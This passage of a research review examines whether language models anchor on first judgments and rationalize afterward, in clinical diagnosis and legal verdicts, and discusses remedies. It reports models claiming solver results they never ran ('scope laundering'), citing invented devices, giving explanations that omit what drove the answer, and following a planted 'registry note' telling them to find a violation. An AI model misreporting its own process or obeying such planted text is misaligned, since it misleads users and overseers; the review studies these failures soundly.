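In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment the same and invented new readings in which the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation and need for extra oxygen got worse or better by a small, moderate or large amount. The table gives the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

| Size of change | Patient gets worse | Patient gets better |
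|---|---|---|
| Small | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Large | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The model revised in the right direction at least 97% of the time when the patient got worse and at least 87% when the patient got better. It also revised more when the change was larger. This is fairly good evidence that models do revise, even a small one with its own earlier assessment in its context.

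The model reacted more to bad news than to good news, partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. An estimate of 20%, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in that direction. The difference then reversed for small changes and shrank for the others. On this adjusted scale, where 0 means an equal response to good and bad news, the difference for large changes was 0.32 among patients with the lowest earlier estimates and between 0.04 and 0.07 in the other three groups.

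Some of the remaining asymmetry may be medically reasonable. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 97% can lose seven points, which is alarming, but can gain only three. The researchers kept the invented readings within physical limits, so an improvement could be smaller than the deterioration it was matched with, and therefore weaker evidence. Even so, a model that raises its estimates more readily than it lowers them will tend to persist in a false alarm.

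### Should the stated risk have mattered?

In one experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the earlier estimate, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average.

By Bayes' rule, a higher starting risk should lead to a higher final estimate, so the 26-point difference isn't a mistake by itself and may even be too small. If the current data are equally likely whether or not the patient will need a ventilator, the final estimates should differ by the full 80 points. If the data favor a ventilator by 5 to 1, the estimate should be 36% from the lower starting risk and 98% from the higher one, a difference of 62 points. The difference falls to 26 points only when the data favor one outcome by about 25 to 1.

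The researchers had made up the earlier estimate and left the space for reasons blank, so it contained no information beyond the current data, although all of this assumes it did. Even the model's real earlier estimate would have added very little. The current data summarized the previous 24 hours, and the last snapshot came 24 hours after admission, so the measurements behind the earlier estimate were already in the summary. A model that moves toward its own earlier number is largely counting the same measurements twice.

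So a reasoner who knew where the number came from should have ignored it, but the model didn't know. The prompt presented the number as the model's own previous assessment. A doctor starting a shift who reads "90% risk" in the notes is right to take it seriously, because a colleague who examined the patient may have noticed something that isn't in the data. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers could see that their number came from a wheel of fortune. If the researchers had told the model that its number was random too, any movement toward it would clearly have been a mistake.

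The experiment shows how a bad estimate can affect later ones, which matters if a hospital runs a model every six hours and gives it the notes it wrote earlier. It doesn't show the model defending the estimate, or whether the number would have influenced the model less if it had come from someone else. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the model's attachment to a visible answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model.

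Zeng and Zhang also report that a misleading earlier estimate increased the average error by 0.262. This is the same result expressed as error, because the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the difference in error between the two extreme estimates has to equal the difference between the model's answers.

### The condition presented first

In the intensive care study, the model received all its data, but a doctor has to ask for it, and a first impression can influence which questions the doctor asks. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed a simulated patient, played by another model, and had to name every condition the patient had. They could ask up to 20 questions and were instructed not to stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis.

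To test the effect of order, the researchers created 195 fictional patients who each had two equally severe conditions. Each patient had two consultations. One opened with three findings that pointed to the first condition, and the other opened with three that pointed to the second, but the patient was otherwise the same.

| Result | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the condition presented first | 65% | 58% |
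| Found the other condition | 32% | 41% |
| Named both | 17% | 24% |
| Named only the condition presented first | 47% | 33% |
| Named only the other condition | 15% | 17% |
| Named neither | 21% | 26% |

When a patient had two conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one presented first about twice as often as the other. Kesmen and colleagues call this anchoring, and their design is good because each condition came first in one consultation and second in the other. However, a model that named only the first condition had made a correct but incomplete diagnosis, so it wasn't defending a wrong one.

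The model also had three findings for one condition before it asked anything, so it would find that condition more often even if it only named conditions it had evidence for. We still need to explain why its questions didn't uncover the other condition.

Kesmen and colleagues studied this in four open models across 216 other consultations. After each question, a fresh copy of the model read the conversation so far and listed the conditions the evidence supported. The first condition presented took a median of four questions to appear on the list, and an equally severe second condition took eleven. In 46% of the consultations, the second condition had still not appeared when the model stopped asking questions.

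The researchers conclude that the interviewing models chose questions that followed the first condition. This would be confirmation bias in the search for evidence, which is harder to notice than a bad argument because every statement the model makes can be true. The fresh copy isn't a perfectly neutral judge, though, because it read the same opening first and could have had the same preference.

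Making GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions didn't help, because it mostly added wrong diagnoses. A better opening helped a little. In a separate group of patients, the researchers replaced two of the first condition's symptoms in the opening with two that both conditions cause, and GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of consultations instead of 37%. The share in which it named both conditions rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be chance. In most of the extra cases where it found the second condition, it missed the first.

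Conversation explains only part of the problem, because the models also missed conditions when they got the complete record at the start and had not given an earlier answer. None named exactly the right conditions in more than 26% of cases, while a simple statistical classifier managed 79% to 99% on one of the two sets of cases, depending on how many conditions the patients had. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models. The models were getting better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive information but still did poorly at listing the possibilities when information was lacking, which is when a first impression forms.

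### One diagnosis for three rounds

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 difficult cases, nearly all of them blood cancers, and made 32 models commit to a diagnosis three times in each. The cases started with an outpatient visit, continued with hospital tests, and ended with detailed genetic and laboratory results. In each round, the model asked for one piece of information at a time until it was ready to give a diagnosis, some alternatives and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

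One patient, a 56-year-old woman who had had a stem cell transplant, had a fever, a dry cough and low oxygen. Qwen3 Next 80B focused on infection in all three rounds. By the third, its diagnosis was a fungal lung infection together with bacteria and influenza, and it never diagnosed the relapse of her original bone marrow disease. Its plan included a bone marrow biopsy, but to look for a different complication.

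Here too, the first diagnosis was partly right. The reference answer for the third round includes fungal pneumonia, and the reviewer judged the model's plan for treating the infection sound. But after finding the infection, the model stopped looking for the more important underlying problem.

A case with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is closer to the false factorization of 9677, although it lasted only one round. A 70-year-old man had a new lump on his ankle. Before asking for any information, the model listed seven possible causes, with Kaposi sarcoma first. It later assumed from two of his medicines that he had HIV, which would make Kaposi sarcoma more likely. But he was HIV-negative and took the medicines to prevent infections after a transplant. The lump was a lymphoma. The false premise supported the model's first idea, but the model wrongly inferred it from real medicines rather than inventing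 it outright.

Such cases seem to be rare. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check 1,008 chains of thought from 17 models, and it found 93 reasoning errors of all kinds, in 89 of the chains (8.8%). The paper lists the most common types as search satisficing (stopping after finding one plausible explanation), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it) and anchoring. If that list is in order of frequency, anchoring accounts for at most 31 errors, or about 3% of the chains of thought.

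The labels don't always show that a model stuck to its first diagnosis. In one case labeled as confirmation bias, Qwen3 Next 80B correctly diagnosed acute myeloid leukemia in the first round, then switched to a rare subtype in the second because of one weak marker, ignoring two others that pointed against it. It used the evidence selectively to support a wrong revision, not to defend its first diagnosis.

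### Why most first mistakes stayed mistakes

Braitsch and colleagues also report that when a model's first diagnosis wasn't fully correct, its third wasn't either in 212 of 323 cases (65.6%). They call this "pronounced diagnostic anchoring". This figure is much larger than the 3% and seems to contradict it.

But a model could change its diagnosis and still count toward the 65.6%. Two-thirds of the 323 first diagnoses were partly correct, and the researchers grouped these with the wrong ones. The third round also required much more detail. In one case, most models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder at first and later recognized that it had turned into leukemia. A doctor would want that revision, yet 26 of 29 ended up in the "deteriorated" group, mostly because they left out part of the leukemia's formal classification.

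The fairer comparison is with models whose first diagnosis was right, and 50.8% of those also failed to give a fully correct diagnosis in the third round. The failure rate after a poor start was about 66%, but harder cases and weaker models could explain much of the difference without any attachment to the first answer. Wrong diagnoses persisted 65.6% of the time and right ones 49.2%, so the rate for wrong diagnoses was a third higher, not nearly double as Braitsch and colleagues write.

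The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These samples are small, but they suggest that persistence is not a fixed property of language models.

The models more often failed to request new evidence than argued against it. They requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results became available, so they missed results that might have led them to revise their diagnoses. Models that requested more information did better overall (a correlation of 0.69).

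This was hard to detect from their explanations. On a 10-point scale for clinical reasoning, 91.1% of the explanations scored at least 6, the threshold for high quality, although the 32 models averaged only 56.3% accuracy. The abstract's claim that reasoning quality "decorrelated from accuracy" is too strong, because the correlation across the 17 models was 0.56. Still, gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning with an accuracy of 56.4%.

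A rating like this can't show whether the explanation produced the diagnosis, because a good explanation written afterwards would get the same score. Only tests that cut the reasoning short, move the answer or plant a hint could show that. If a model recognizes a diagnosis at once, the reasoning could well have little effect on it, just as it rarely changed the answers to Lanham and colleagues' school science questions. A diagnosis that depends on combining several test results may need the reasoning.

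### Familiar answers to unusual patients

A model's first judgment can also come from its training. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote mARC, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one.

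In one question, a patient who takes blood thinners is unusually drowsy. Normally a doctor would worry about bleeding in the brain and order a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right choice is to ask for more information. GPT-4o argued that bleeding was possible because the patient's brain activity was abnormal.

Another question involved a blood pressure reading that the patient's amputation had made unreliable. The usual response is to measure again. OpenAI's o1 chose to do so on the patient's forehead, and its explanation cited specialized cuffs for this purpose, which don't exist. DeepSeek R1 made the same mistake. This is a clear case of confabulation, because the invented device makes the usual answer seem possible.

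Kim and colleagues tested models available in December 2024. The best four scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. In January 2026, the same group (Shidara, Prem and colleagues) published much better results in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Neither its score nor those of GPT-5.1, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed significantly from the physicians'. GPT-5.1 rejected the forehead reading and treated the patient according to the other signs.

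The improvement is large and matches von Recum and colleagues' finding that reasoning models usually recovered from planted mistakes. But "not significantly different" is an easy result to get when the comparison is with only five physicians, whose true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. The questions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Just over half include the option of seeking more information, so a model that had only become more cautious would do better on many of them, which would still be progress for a medical model but not quite flexible reasoning.

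Shidara and colleagues also suggest that the best models may be less prone to the effect than people are, because the top five models confidently answered 55% to 70% of the questions that most of the physicians had missed. But choosing questions because people got them wrong guarantees that people score badly on them. The physicians averaged 73% on the other 80 questions, so the comparison reflects how the researchers picked the questions more than it reflects who is more flexible.

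### When a doctor names the diagnosis first

In practice, a doctor will often tell the model what they think is wrong with the patient. The model should usually give this opinion some weight. How much depends on the model's confidence and the doctor's reliability, as with the advisers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

How far the model should move toward a doctor's opinion also depends on what the doctor knows. It should move further if the doctor has examined the patient than if the doctor has only read the same notes as the model, because in that case the same thing could easily mislead both. A patient who suggests a diagnosis usually knows less about diseases than a doctor but more about the symptoms, so the model should give more weight to what the patient felt than to what the patient thinks it was.

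After a model reads a doctor's reasoning, its list of possible diagnoses usually overlaps more with the doctor's. The overlap alone can't show whether this is good judgment or sycophancy. At this point, the model isn't defending a first judgment. But once it has written its own argument for the doctor's diagnosis, that argument becomes part of the conversation. If a test result then contradicts the diagnosis, both the doctor's opinion and the model's own earlier text bias it toward keeping the diagnosis.

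A second opinion is useful to a doctor because it could differ from the first. If a model would have supported whichever diagnosis the doctor named, its agreement shouldn't make the doctor any more confident.

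## Law: does the verdict depend on the authority cited for it?

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether those reasons produce the decisions. On the traditional view, called formalism, judges reach a verdict by applying established rules to the facts. The legal realists of the early 20th century argued that policy preferences and personal quirks also influence judges, which suggests that a judge may choose an outcome first and then look for law to support it. If the realists were right, a model that does the same is imitating how judges work.

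One reply is that a justification can be sound no matter how the judge found it. If a judge has a hunch that a tenant should win and then finds a statute that does protect the tenant, the statute is no less binding because the hunch came first.

This works well when a bad justification would have failed. But legal sources often conflict, and a skilled lawyer can write a respectable argument for either side. If the judge could have written an equally good opinion for the landlord, the opinion for the tenant is weak evidence that the tenant should have won. So it helps to know whether the verdict would have changed if the law had been different.

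### What judges leave out

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a military leader whom a war crimes tribunal had convicted of aiding an army's crimes. The outcome depended on whether the prosecution had to show that he "specifically directed" his help toward those crimes.

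Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Only the precedent was supposed to matter legally. They later ran the experiment on 91 students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

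The table shows by how many percentage points each factor changed the chance of upholding the conviction, according to Posner and Saran's simplest statistical model.

| Group | Precedent favors reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | +15 | +35 |
| Students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

The judges' +15 is in the wrong direction but could easily be due to chance, while their +35 probably isn't. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but the judges did so only 40% of the time.

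No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and 61% cited precedent, which had no detectable effect on the group's verdicts. This is good evidence for the realists, although it comes from one case and about eight judges per version. It also can't show that any particular judge gave false reasons, and a judge who left out sympathy may not have been dishonest, since people often don't know what influenced them. Posner and Saran add that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind, which would make it legally relevant.

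GPT-4o looks like the better formalist here, but its reasons were less closely connected to its verdicts than that suggests. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect and the effect of precedent disappeared, yet it cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. They also told it to apply each of five judicial philosophies to the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, and when they asked for a realist approach, it wrote a less legalistic defense of the same verdict. The precedent supported that verdict, so GPT-4o may have had a good reason to keep it, but its explanation clearly depended on the philosophy named in the prompt.

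Sympathy did affect GPT-4o when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and its explanations again left sympathy out. They say this made it more like the judges. But by their own description, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of how sympathy affected the judges.

Of eight sets of runs with newer models that could read all the documents in full, three showed the same kind of sympathy effect as the judges, one showed the reverse and four showed neither. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had read summaries of the longest documents. But they also write that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. If so, the summaries can't explain why it missed them.

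They also point out a problem with making an AI judge behave like a human one. A perfect copy would decide cases the way legal realists describe but justify its decisions in formalist terms, so its opinions wouldn't explain its decisions.

### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited But Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They gave seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) cases from four legal benchmarks and told them to name the law they relied on. Then they replaced that authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same, and checked whether the written verdict changed.

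Suppose prison staff read an inmate's medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then decides whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not Article 3.

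| Benchmark | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR (European human rights cases) | The article of the Convention | 31.0–65.5% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) | The area of law the case might belong to | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The obligation the contract might contain | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD (US court decisions) | The name of the precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

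The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. They are right, because the prompt required the models to name one. But the low rates of change look worse than they are.

The CaseHOLD result is the least worrying. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text and the five possible answers unchanged. A lawyer who understood the passage would keep the same answer. The models were right 73% to 83% of the time, so the passage probably contained most of what they needed.

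In the other three benchmarks, changing the authority also changes the question, and both questions can have the same correct answer. For each pair of articles, the researchers used 15 cases that violated the first article and 15 that didn't. If none of the 30 cases violated the second article, a perfect model would change its verdict in half of them. So changing the verdict in 40% or 50% of cases isn't necessarily a failure.

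ContractNLI shows why the overall rate of changed verdicts can mislead. The correct answers differed in 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed 40% of its verdicts. Qwen3-8B came close to that rate, at 43.3%, but it changed its verdict in only eight of the 12 agreements where it should have, and in five of the 18 where it shouldn't have.

The study generally measures dependence rather than error. It can show error only in cases like these, where the two correct answers differ, because a model that gives the same verdict both times must be wrong once. In such cases, five models changed 21.4% to 53.3% of their verdicts on ECHR and 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS, while coin flips would change about half. These models often gave the same answer to two legal questions that required different ones, whatever law they cited.

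That still doesn't show that the models decided first and justified afterwards. A model that misunderstands Article 3 would make the same mistake even if it reached its verdict by reasoning from that misunderstanding. Some of the changes were also due to instability, since rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts on ECHR, a bit less than half as many as changing the article did.

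To find out when each verdict was settled, Sadhu and colleagues decoded the model's leaning from its activations at the end of every sentence. On ECHR, no verdict settled before the model first named the authority. This may be only weak evidence against a pre-committed answer, because the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have started too late to detect an earlier commitment.

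They also added a fake "registry note" to the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. The verdict matched the note in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but in many of those the model would have found a violation anyway. The note changed 18.5% to 41.4% of verdicts. That is a serious problem for a legal tool, though changing the article had a larger effect for four of the five models tested.

### Good reasoning and correct predictions

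A model's verdict may not come from its legal reasoning, even if that reasoning is good. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression and asked it to predict, with reasons, whether the Court had found a violation. Three law students compared its reasoning in 22 cases with the Court's and scored each step for completeness.

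GPT-5.4 was right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. A prompt with expert instructions produced the most complete reasoning but did not make the predictions more accurate. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction scored 4.27 out of 5 on average, and reasoning that led to a wrong one scored 4.20. The correlation between reasoning score and correctness was 0.08.

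The data are too limited to support Raina and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the reasoning carries essentially no information about whether the prediction is right. GPT-5.4 made only four or five wrong predictions with each prompt, nearly all the scores were near the top of the scale, and the students' exact scores agreed little more than would be expected by chance, so the study could easily have missed a real connection.

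Their example about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner is more informative. With the expert instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the restriction unlawful. Under the Convention, an unlawful restriction is a violation, so the analysis could have ended there. Instead, the model left the point vague and moved on to the next steps. It also gave weight to a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court had overturned. The European Court found the restriction lawful and proportionate, but unlike the model, it had heard from the parties.

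The researchers also found a bias toward predicting a violation. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar lean toward yes or no with reversed questions, but here the biased answer would usually be right, because most of the cases were violations.

### Citing a proof that nobody ran

Software can check some legal conclusions almost as strictly as Lean checks mathematics. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A contract clause *P* entails a claim *H* if *P* and "not *H*" can't both be true, and contradicts *H* if *P* and *H* can't both be true. Otherwise the clause leaves the claim open.

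This standard is stricter than ordinary legal reading. For example, one clause says that the recipient may use confidential information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this doesn't rule out use for purposes outside the agreement, because the clause never says that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabeled 400 ContractNLI examples by this standard, they moved 89 from entailed or contradicted to open.

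In one version, five models then classified the claim directly from the text. In another, they translated the clause and the claim into logic and had to report the result of running the solver. The researchers also ran the solver themselves. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Answered directly | Reported a solver result | Solver actually run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
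| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The models often reported a result that differed from what the solver returned when it was run. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid code lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because the model reasons informally and presents its answer as the output of a formal procedure. Of the findings in this area, this is the closest to a model citing an authority that played no part in its decision.

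Yet every model was more accurate when it reported a result without running the solver than when the solver ran. The solver can guarantee only that a conclusion follows from the formulas it receives, and the models wrote those formulas badly. Llama's code was still unusable in 28.7% of cases after three rounds of repair. In another case, a model translating a clause about returning documents added obligations that the clause didn't contain. So a false report of a proof often accompanied a correct answer, as with the flawed solutions to math problems that models approved. A lawyer who relied on the report would be right more often than one who relied on the solver, but would wrongly believe that the solver had proved the answer.

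### A sentence and a pair of dice

In a 2006 study of anchoring, Englich and colleagues had experienced legal professionals roll two dice before choosing a sentence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average sentence was 5.28 months after a roll of 3 and 7.81 months after a roll of 9.

Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the test for Jev, an AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. They gave it the total of two dice, then described a shoplifting case and asked for a sentence of between three and nine months. They collected 500 responses for each total. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. The difference of 0.30 months is about an eighth of the human effect.

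That comparison favors Jev because its reported sentence is an average over the whole scale, weighted by the probability it gives each option. If it spread its probability evenly, the average would be six months whatever the dice showed. Jev's average confidence never exceeded 17.6%, so its probabilities were widely spread, which would tend to hide any influence from the dice. Its sentences also fell slightly as the dice total rose from 2 to 4, whereas a simple anchor would have raised them.

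Jev gives no reasons, so the test provides no evidence about rationalization. The professionals' case is more troubling, because when the dice influence a judge's sentence, the judge will presumably cite the seriousness of the crime in the written opinion.

### A wrong verdict and contrary law

The most direct test would let a model reach its own wrong verdict, then show it law that contradicts the verdict and record how it responds. No legal study found so far does this, but several come close.

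Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had twelve copies of a model play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*. They failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs. In most runs, the prompt assigned each juror's first vote. When the jurors chose for themselves, those running on GPT-4o changed an average of 0.7 votes per run, and those running on Llama 4 Scout changed 3.3. These runs come closest to showing models holding on to their own verdicts, but there were only three with each model, the jurors were playing stubborn characters, and nobody introduced any new law.

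In Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 models acted as jurors with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were the same in both conditions, which Wu compares to human jurors making up their minds early. But Wu appears to have collected the two verdicts separately, so the models had no earlier verdict to stick to. An emotional plea may also be a poor reason to change a verdict.

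Other studies test whether models adopt someone else's mistake. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as judges adopted an error planted in a lawyer's argument in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They usually avoided the error without mentioning it. When the prompt stated their obligations, the share of rulings that corrected the error rose from 9% to 25%. By contrast, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that when they altered details such as dates and exceptions in official European Union documents, models tended to rely on the altered text over what they had learned in training. This tendency was stronger in larger models.

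Two other studies test skills that a model would need to revise a verdict, though neither has the model reconsider a verdict of its own. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models often answered "unknown" when they had to confirm that one case had overruled another. They did better at rejecting impossible claims, such as an earlier case overruling a later one, which they could do from the dates alone. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) examines whether models choose a legal holding when none of the options is correct.

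Law would suit the missing experiment because lawyers can say roughly how strong a contrary authority is. A binding decision from a higher court should reverse the verdict, while a foreign decision might only weaken it. Researchers could take cases that a model first decides wrongly and show it either a binding or a foreign decision against its verdict, hiding that verdict in half of the runs, as Kumaran and colleagues did with first answers.

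Lawyers would also need to read how the model dealt with the contrary decision, because a model defending a wrong verdict could invent a factual difference to set that decision aside. A judge can legitimately set a precedent aside by showing that its facts were different.

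## What procedure and training can change

A change in procedure or training can make a model more likely to drop a wrong answer, make it report more accurately where its answer came from, or only make its text look better. These effects are easy to confuse because well-argued text looks much the same in each case.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If a model sticks to an answer because it has already written it, changing what the model sees or writes first should help. Hiding the first answer and adding "Wait" both helped. If the model's internal state had already determined the answer, or if training rewarded the model for arguing, a better prompt may not be enough, and developers may have to change the training.

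### Evidence first, verdict later

If a written verdict pulls the later reasons into line, a model should write down its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open models that judged which of two summaries of a document was better. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers then added labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from older summarizing software. They used five versions:

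- No labels.
- True labels.
- Flipped labels.
- Placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information.
- Flipped labels first, then the true ones.

"True" is a loose word here, because when a language model wrote both summaries, one of the two labels was false either way.

The judges followed one of three protocols. In the plain one, they gave a verdict with a brief explanation. The structured one added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes with quotations on each criterion and couldn't edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone before giving its verdict. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The ranges cover the five judges.

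| Protocol | Verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared | Shift toward the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Structured | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Locked notes | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

The locked notes made a big difference, only partly because those judges called more ties. The structured judges also called a tie in 71% to 84% of comparisons when they saw no labels, yet they still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed.

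But the rules of the protocol guarantee part of the improvement. A judge that may score only from locked notes can't use a new label or any other new information, even evidence that a summary contains a forged quotation. Tapwal and colleagues tested only information that shouldn't have mattered, so their result shows resistance to an irrelevant cue, not better revision. The quotations make the reasons easier to check, but the judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so the labels may have biased the notes.

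The structured protocol did worse than the plain one on padding, but this may not be evidence against reasoning before judging. Its printed prompt has the judge give its verdict before its explanation, so the two protocols may have differed only in the length of their checklists. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. If a grader doesn't need a label, the simplest fix is to delete it.

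*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar order to conversations. The agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. This should help it resist empty objections, but it also lets the agent see its own answer, which made Gemma 3 12B overconfident. Recording the evidence without the answer might be safer.

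### Looking for a test that could fail

A model can also keep a wrong idea by never testing it in a way that could disprove it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 will hear yes and learn very little. Trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a yes and show that the guess was wrong. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, and they had tried far more triples that broke their own guess than the others had.

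Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eight language models play a version of this game. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. The researchers ran three of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven setups with 80 games each. To measure confirmation bias, they divided the number of triples that did not fit the model's current guess by the number that did. A lower ratio means more bias.

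They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites has the model pick one property of the last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal has the model look for two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks one rule then counts as an example of the other instead of a failure. The table shows how often the models found the rule, averaged over the setups.

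| Setups | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The abstract reports a rise from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the setups with reasoning. Across all eleven setups, the rise is from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal made the models without reasoning perform worse, perhaps because they had no reasoning steps in which to keep track of two rules.

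The ratio is an unreliable measure of how well a model searches. Turning reasoning on lowered it in all three Qwen3 models, from 0.50 to 0.14 in the largest, while their success rates went up. A triple that fits the guess can also show that the guess is wrong, if the true rule is narrower. The success rate is also flawed, because a game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model dropped that guess a round later.

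Jhaveri and colleagues then collected 72,000 test moves, with the reasoning behind them, from games that teacher models had played with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, including games the teachers had failed to solve. They trained Qwen3 models simply to imitate these moves under the ordinary prompt. The trained models then did about as well without the special prompt as their teachers had done with it.

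The habit also transferred to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children, the player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. The trained models did better than untrained ones, but not as well as untrained models given the special prompt. In mathematics, the researchers told a model whenever its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. Training raised the share of problems that the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved from 33% to 60% on one competition and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were small enough that they could be due to chance (73% to 80% and 52% to 54%).

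These scores include the first attempt, so better first answers could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also told the model every time that it was wrong, so it never had to notice a mistake by itself and never risked changing a correct answer. The training seems to improve revision once something else has found the error, but it isn't designed to make the model's reasons more honest.

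### Teaching a model to ignore a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to stop suggested answers from having any effect on GPT-3.5, a model that is long out of date. They asked it 10,000 questions without a suggested answer and saved its responses, half of them with reasoning. Then they added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question and trained the model to give the saved response anyway. This training needs no correct answers, because the target is the model's own response without the suggestion.

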